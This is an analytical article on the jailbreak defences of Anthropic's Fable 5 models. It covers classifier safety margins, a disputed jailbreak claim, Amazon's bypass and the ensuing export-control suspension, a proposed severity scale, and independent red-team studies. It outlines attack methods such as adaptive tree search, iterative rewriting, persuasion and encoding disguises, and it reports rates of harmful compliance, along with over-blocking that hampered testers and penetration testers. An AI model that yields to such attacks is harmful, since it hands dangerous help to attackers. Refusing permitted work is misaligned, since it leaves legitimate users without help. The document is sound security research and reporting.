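Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only selected organisations that defend important software could use it. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to block those abilities.

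Like other chatbots, Fable 5 was trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs alongside *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

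The company also looks for misuse afterwards. It keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. It promises not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic can use these records to detect an attack spread over many requests, like the 2025 espionage campaign. It admits that the policy has damaged customers' goodwill.

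Anthropic calls this combination *defence in depth*. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, the mistakes are related, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may get it past a classifier too. Still, the classifiers are separate programs, so getting the model to stop refusing doesn't switch them off.

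### The safety margin

In simplified form, a classifier gives each request a score s for how harmful it looks and blocks the request if s is at or above a threshold t. The choice of t sets two error rates:

- missed harm = P(s < t | the request is harmful)
- false alarms = P(s ≥ t | the request is harmless)

Lowering t reduces the first and raises the second. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the *safety margin*. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

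A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a harmful request scores 90 out of 100, and a clever disguise takes 25 points off. The request then gets through if the threshold is 80, but not if it is 50. The same disguise could still get a milder request past the lower threshold, such as one that scored 60 because its purpose was unclear, but the attacker would gain little from it.

Anthropic therefore sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. The newspaper, for example, might give its crossword chatbot a filter that protects the solutions and, as a safety margin, also blocks small hints, such as whether 7 down is a noun. A *minor* jailbreak unlocks only something in that margin, such as the hint. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak extracts the solution to 7 down, and a *universal* jailbreak is a phrase that unlocks the solution to any clue.

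Applying this to hacking is harder because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic later published the four categories of request that it trains the classifiers to distinguish. In the table, an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
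| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

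This caution limited what honest users could do. Penetration testers could not use Fable 5 for much of their ordinary work, and most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused their test prompts or passed them to Opus. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that merely asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks set off a classifier.

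### What testers found before the release

The safeguards were developed from *constitutional classifiers*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025. The *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes how Anthropic applied the method to hacking. Developers collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then kept adding new attacks from automated attackers, focusing on long tasks carried out by agents.

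By January 2026, a newer version had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this a first for Anthropic's method, though testers still found narrower jailbreaks. The advantage may not have lasted long. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger automated attack that needs only a model's responses, and in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

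Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations test it. Outside testers seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. One partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, first on their own and then combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. That is a good result against static attacks, but most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also passed static tests.

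AISI's result was less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made "progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. CNAS, citing the model's documentation, reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition.

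Anthropic never promised complete protection. It said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually, and that it aimed to make finding them take enough time and resources that it could catch them. Resilient Cyber points to a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a working attack exists but not how hard it is to find, and Anthropic's strategy depends on that difficulty.

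### Pliny's disputed claim

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny described a method that used several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a long-standing weakness of language models, but had not got past the classifiers. A wider search of recent use found no dangerous content that had got past them.

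The first point is plausible, since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 and its answer could be mistaken for a successful jailbreak. But only Anthropic can check which model wrote an answer. In its reply, Anthropic also defines a "true" jailbreak more strictly than most researchers do, requiring meaningful help with a high-risk activity. That definition would exclude many of the successes counted in other studies, including answers that only repeat what a search engine would find.

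### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested heavily in the company. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan relates that Politico quoted a source as saying the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

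Officials and Anthropic's executives spoke several times the next day. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

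*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report by Freifeld and Shepardson, describes the letter. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law, which an export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used before. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

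### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The administration says it turned to export controls because Anthropic would not cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

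People close to Anthropic told reporters that officials had demanded that the company withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and had given no details of the threat. The same people denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release.

Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn on 12 June and that Anthropic didn't withdraw it until the letter arrived. During the calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about whether he also turned down a repair, and whether officials had told him enough to make one possible. Outsiders can't settle this because most of the evidence comes from unnamed people defending one side. The complaint about known risks is weaker, because Anthropic had said publicly at launch that jailbreaks would probably succeed.

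### How serious the bypass was

Fox Business reports that officials believed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the National Security Agency (NSA) examined Amazon's findings and concluded that the guardrails could be removed. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Semafor could not establish which group or how. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company.

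Anthropic gave a far milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order. It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

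Some outsiders agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and judged that the prompts supported defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

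The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already get, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. A bypass that uncovers simple flaws in one body of code might uncover harder ones elsewhere, and the way to find out is to test it on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account of the tests covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. The officials' claim that the bypass gave access to everything has even less public support, since they have released no example.

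Anthropic's own categories also cast some doubt on its description of the bypass as minor. They list writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit. The demonstration is unlikely to do much damage because Haiku 4.5 can reproduce it, but the safeguards apparently let through a kind of output they were meant to stop.

The underlying disagreement was about whether to compare models by their jailbreaks or by their abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because all models have such jailbreaks. An administration official replied, in effect, that other models were less dangerous because they had not reached Mythos's level of ability. The reply has some merit, since the same jailbreak matters more in a more capable model, but it doesn't show that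 this jailbreak gave access to the stronger abilities.

Officials may also have wanted time to strengthen the government's own national security systems. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until that was done, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If so, fixing the reported jailbreak would not have been enough to end the lockdown.

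### The return of the model

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost daily. Its first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The company made further fixes, and agencies approved them one by one. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

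The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure was measured against one known technique, a static attack, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against an adaptive one. The wider safety margin gives some protection against adaptive attacks, because a new variation has to look clearly safe to get through.

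Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This conflicts somewhat with the unnamed official's account that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a flaw that a government wants fixed. Both assessments are secondhand, and each comes from a single source. Resilient Cyber also says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement.

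When Anthropic got its models back, and perhaps in exchange, it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no common way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

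An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

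If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and looks up the total:

final level ≥ level for (gain + breadth + ease + discoverability).

The inequality means that the total sets a minimum level. Assessors cannot lower that level, but they may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another one.

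Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the gain would be zero. At the other end of the scale, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

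By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and so count as CJS-0, however easily it worked, but by the officials' account it could be critical. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have focused it on something people can test, namely what the jailbroken model does that other available tools can't.

### Objections to the scale

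Resilient Cyber objects that the companies would own the system that rates their models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing its own AI scoring system. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the choice, but the companies' conflict of interest is real.

He also thinks the scale repeats a mistake from ordinary software security. For nearly two decades, organisations have rated software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which measures how bad a flaw is in theory. It leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and what the affected computer does. The article cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Similarly, a jailbreak matters more when the model controls a company's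 live systems than when it answers customers' questions, but the four criteria don't record the difference.

Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools also means that if one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, its abilities count as "already available", and the same output from other developers' models scores lower. The lower score is a fair measure of what one more jailbreak adds, but if every developer reasons this way, standards can slip across the industry without any single jailbreak looking serious. Adding the scores together is also a problem, because a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain, even though publicity matters little when a technique offers almost nothing.

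CNAS proposed a rival scheme four days before Anthropic announced its own. Under it, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. Three of its four criteria roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the content is and how widely people can obtain it. The fourth, *depth*, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agents' work. Depth would have helped describe AISI's attack on Fable 5, which started with single exchanges and extended to agents within days.

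### What changed in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its classifiers work in two stages. A *probe*, a simple detector that uses the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to hacking. A trained language model, which takes more compute to run, then checks only the flagged traffic. The two results together determine whether a request is blocked.

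Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than Fable 5, but the company also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Better classifiers can achieve both by separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately. Part of the drop in false alarms also comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and blocks the search only in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. By September, every user could therefore get much of what Amazon's researchers had to bypass the safeguards to get in June, though the model still blocked writing exploits.

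Much of Fable 5.1's safety now comes from its classifiers. Without them, the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks when the classifiers are on, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests they block.

Anthropic says jailbreaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but possible, and that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This assurance is narrower than its statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. "Critical" is now the top level of Anthropic's own scale, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated high.

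## Two independent tests of the best-defended models

Outsiders can't check most of what Anthropic reports about its safeguards, but they can attack the models and publish the results. Two organisations did this on a large scale in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence obtained more than 3,200 harmful answers from three Claude models, including Fable 5. FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on Fable 5 and found none that worked reliably.

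### An automated attacker with 7,826 requests

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco of the Italian institute tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It could send messages to the target models and read their replies, but had no access to their internals.

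Two of the four kinds of attack were adaptive. In *tree search*, the attacker writes several versions of a request, scores the replies, drops the weak versions and develops the promising ones for up to three rounds. In *iterative refinement*, the attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal, up to 12 times in each of eight parallel runs. *Persuasion* rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without using the target's reply. *Static obfuscation* applies six fixed disguises, such as the Base64 encoding that worked in 2023.

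During the attacks, a fast automatic scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then assessed each flagged answer, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them rated it harmful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the 6,840 flagged answers harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. Under the four-of-five rule, no judge can confirm or veto a jailbreak on its own. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed at least 99% of the flagged answers.

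The panel can discard the scorer's false alarms but can't catch harmful answers the scorer missed, so the true rates may be higher. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small sample of confirmed answers from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or an educational framing but then supplied the material. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts such answers as jailbreaks because the attacker still gets the content. That reasoning holds when the answer gives a working procedure, but a charity might publish the same list of tactics as a warning. The study doesn't measure how much the answers added to what an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

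### The newest model did worst

The table gives the share of attempts that produced a confirmed harmful answer. A tree search on one request counts as one attempt, however many prompts it sends.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
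| Iterative refinement (part of the list) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The third row gives the fairest comparison because all three models faced the same two attacks on all 7,826 requests. In nearly 47,000 static obfuscation attempts on each model, Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers and Fable 5 gave 17.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest combined attack success rate. Most of the deterioration from Fable 5 was in persuasion, which succeeded about 18 times as often on the newer model and takes the least effort of the attacks that still work. A company that upgraded to Fable 5.1 but relied on Fable 5's test results would have underestimated the risk.

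The ranking depends partly on how many of the panel's five judges must vote to confirm a jailbreak. Opus 4.8 is the weakest model if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are required. Fable 5 does best at every threshold. Even when all five judges had to agree, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

The models also failed on different subjects. On cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. This pattern fits Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers cover hacking but not manipulation or fraud.

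Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". "Reliably" is a strong word when more than nine in ten attacks failed. The study shows that a program can get some harmful answers in every category without a human expert, usually within its first two rounds of rewriting. But it mostly ran each attack once per request, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining requests would succeed with more attempts.

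### When the model returned nothing

Fable 5 returned no text at all in 43.9% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. An empty reply can't be harmful, so silence lowers the success rate. Franco therefore also calculated the rate among attempts that drew some text:

P(harmful | some text) = P(harmful) / P(some text).

Franco describes these as attempts that the model "answered", but any reply that wasn't empty counts as an answer, including a written refusal.

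| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew some text | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, success among those | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, success among those | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

On this measure, tree search broke Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 about equally often, but the success rate of persuasion still differed widely across all three models. Franco infers that Fable 5 seemed to resist tree search better mostly because it replied less often, and that the models really do differ in how well they resist persuasion.

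The inference about tree search is the less certain of the two because the adjusted rates are based on different sets of requests. Fable 5 may have replied to the milder requests but not the most dangerous ones, or the reverse.

It also matters why the replies were empty. If Anthropic's classifiers blocked them, the protection is real and an attacker would face the unadjusted rate. If a technical fault caused them, they aren't evidence about safety. The study doesn't establish the cause. Blocking by classifiers is plausible, but when the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 normally answers it instead, so blocking should leave few empty replies.

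Leaving requests unanswered is a problem if it also affects honest users, but Franco tested only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a newer index that credits models for refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and for answering harmless ones.

### A different attacker

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and with a newer attacker, which weakens the comparison with Fable 5. The attacker was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 instead of a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the model that scored replies during the tree search also changed. A better attacker would raise the success rate on Fable 5.1 even if Fable 5.1 were no weaker than Fable 5.

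Franco gives three reasons to think that the new attacker doesn't explain everything. If it did, all the attacks should have improved by a similar factor, but success rose by a factor of about 1.7 for tree search and 18 for persuasion. No success rate should have fallen, but the rate for tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The two attackers are also similar in size and come from the same family.

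The first reason is weaker than it looks. Tree search can make up for clumsy writing by trying again, but persuasion gets only one chance, so an attacker that writes better might improve persuasion much more than tree search. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would resolve the uncertainty, but Franco has not done this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacker.

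### FAR.AI's search for reusable jailbreaks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are harder to find than a single harmful answer. They call a jailbreak universal if the same technique gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one domain. Their five domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

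The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write 72 requests for each domain. Half were plainly harmful. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose.

The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen, all of them static attacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that passed that stage on all 72.

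| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every combination. On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model.

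Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on Grok 4.5, although ten of the expert's combinations had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result by describing a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain.

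The biology result is also uncertain because the judge model missed many successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to rate whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful information. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% bar.

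The judge won't miss the same share of successes for every jailbreak, since the ten on Grok 4.3 did meet the threshold. But "none found" is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, because the judge missed a larger share of successes in biology than the 11.4% it missed in cybersecurity. Missed successes are less of a worry for the best-defended models, because people who read 200 randomly chosen replies to attacks on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful jailbreaks.

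### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total cost of the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who tests random combinations on eight requests each, runs the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

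price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination,

with an increase if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found none on either model.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there was no success to price, so the researchers calculated a lower limit. If a share p of all combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none is

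(1 − p)^1000,

which is about 5% when p is 0.003. They can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than three combinations in 1,000 are universal. Someone drawing at random would have to go through more than 300 on average, which they price at $14,200.

This figure depends largely on the size of the test, since a longer search would have either raised it or found a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gets the same $14,200 limit in biology because the random search found no jailbreak there either.

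FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, but this compares an average for Grok 4.5 with a modelled limit for Fable 5. When modelled costs are used for all the models, with the cheapest domain for each of the weaker ones, Fable 5 costs at least 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 and 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the calculation.

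The limit applies only to an attacker who draws at random from this collection of static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on every request would have required too many resources, and they acknowledge that such attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models. They present their test as a minimum standard that an insecure model can still pass.

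### Equal success rates at different costs

In computer security, a system's *work factor* is the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that a success rate after a fixed number of tries does not show how much effort an attacker needs.

Suppose an attacker tests two models on 100 harmful requests each. The attacker has up to ten tries per request, at 10 cents a try, and moves on to the next request once a try succeeds. Both models eventually comply with 90 requests, but model A does so on the first try and model B on the tenth.

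- Model A: (90 × 1) + (10 × 10) = 190 tries, or $19 in total and about 21 cents per success.
- Model B: 100 × 10 = 1,000 tries, or $100 in total and about $1.11 per success.

Both have an attack success rate of 90%, yet model B costs five times as much to break.

One try can also cost far more than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure this in arithmetic operations, using the approximation that one pass of text through a model takes

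2 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 250 tokens, that is 4 trillion operations. They then calculate the average computation an attack has used per request by the time it has succeeded on half of the requests. On the base version of Tulu 3, where every attack eventually reached a 100% success rate, GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach the halfway point and fixed templates needed 9.2 trillion.

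Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut the success rate of iterative rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They suggest this is because the training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Fable 5.1's results are similarly mixed, better on child safety under tree search and much worse under persuasion.

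The amount of computing an attack needs is an imperfect measure of robustness because larger models take more computing to run. Reaching the halfway point with GCG took 20 times as much computing on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so much of the increase comes from running a larger model. Measuring in dollars has a similar flaw, since a model would look less robust after its developer cut the price.

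However hard a jailbreak was to find, once somebody publishes it, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks therefore protects a commercial model better than an open-weight one, because a developer can't block them on copies people have already downloaded.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a model is to break by the hours of skilled work it takes. In 2025, its experts broke one system in 10 minutes and another in more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, partly because a publicly known jailbreak worked on the first while the second required a new one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

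The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute notes that some safeguards cover only certain kinds of misuse, and that developers can block a subject more easily if it has few harmless uses. A model that is very hard to break on biological weapons can therefore be easy to break on fraud.

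The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 mentioned in the last section. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, or Davies's team may have found one that recombining known tricks would miss.

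At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, far less than $14,200. So the FAR.AI limit is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports a simpler measure from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems. 0DIN tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Of these, 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Fable 5 was withdrawn before 0DIN finished testing it.

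Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is or what counts as a working jailbreak, so we can't turn the counts into success rates. The counts also measure resistance to old attacks, some of which Anthropic may have trained its models to refuse. Still, the fall from 91 to 11 is large and agrees with Franco's finding that static disguises rarely work on Fable 5.

### How both results can be true

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 appear in all three sets of results. For 0DIN, the table shows the number of jailbreaks that worked to some degree, whether or not they were universal.

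| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Franco: tree search and persuasion, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% |
| Franco: tree search and persuasion, cybersecurity only | 9.24% | 0.28% |
| FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 0 |
| 0DIN: known jailbreaks that still worked | 91 | at least 11 |

In the Italian study, the attacker could write a new prompt for every request, and any one harmful answer counted. In the FAR.AI study, a single technique had to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. Someone who made up a new story for each clue might get the crossword chatbot to reveal eight of a hundred solutions without finding a phrase that works on most clues.

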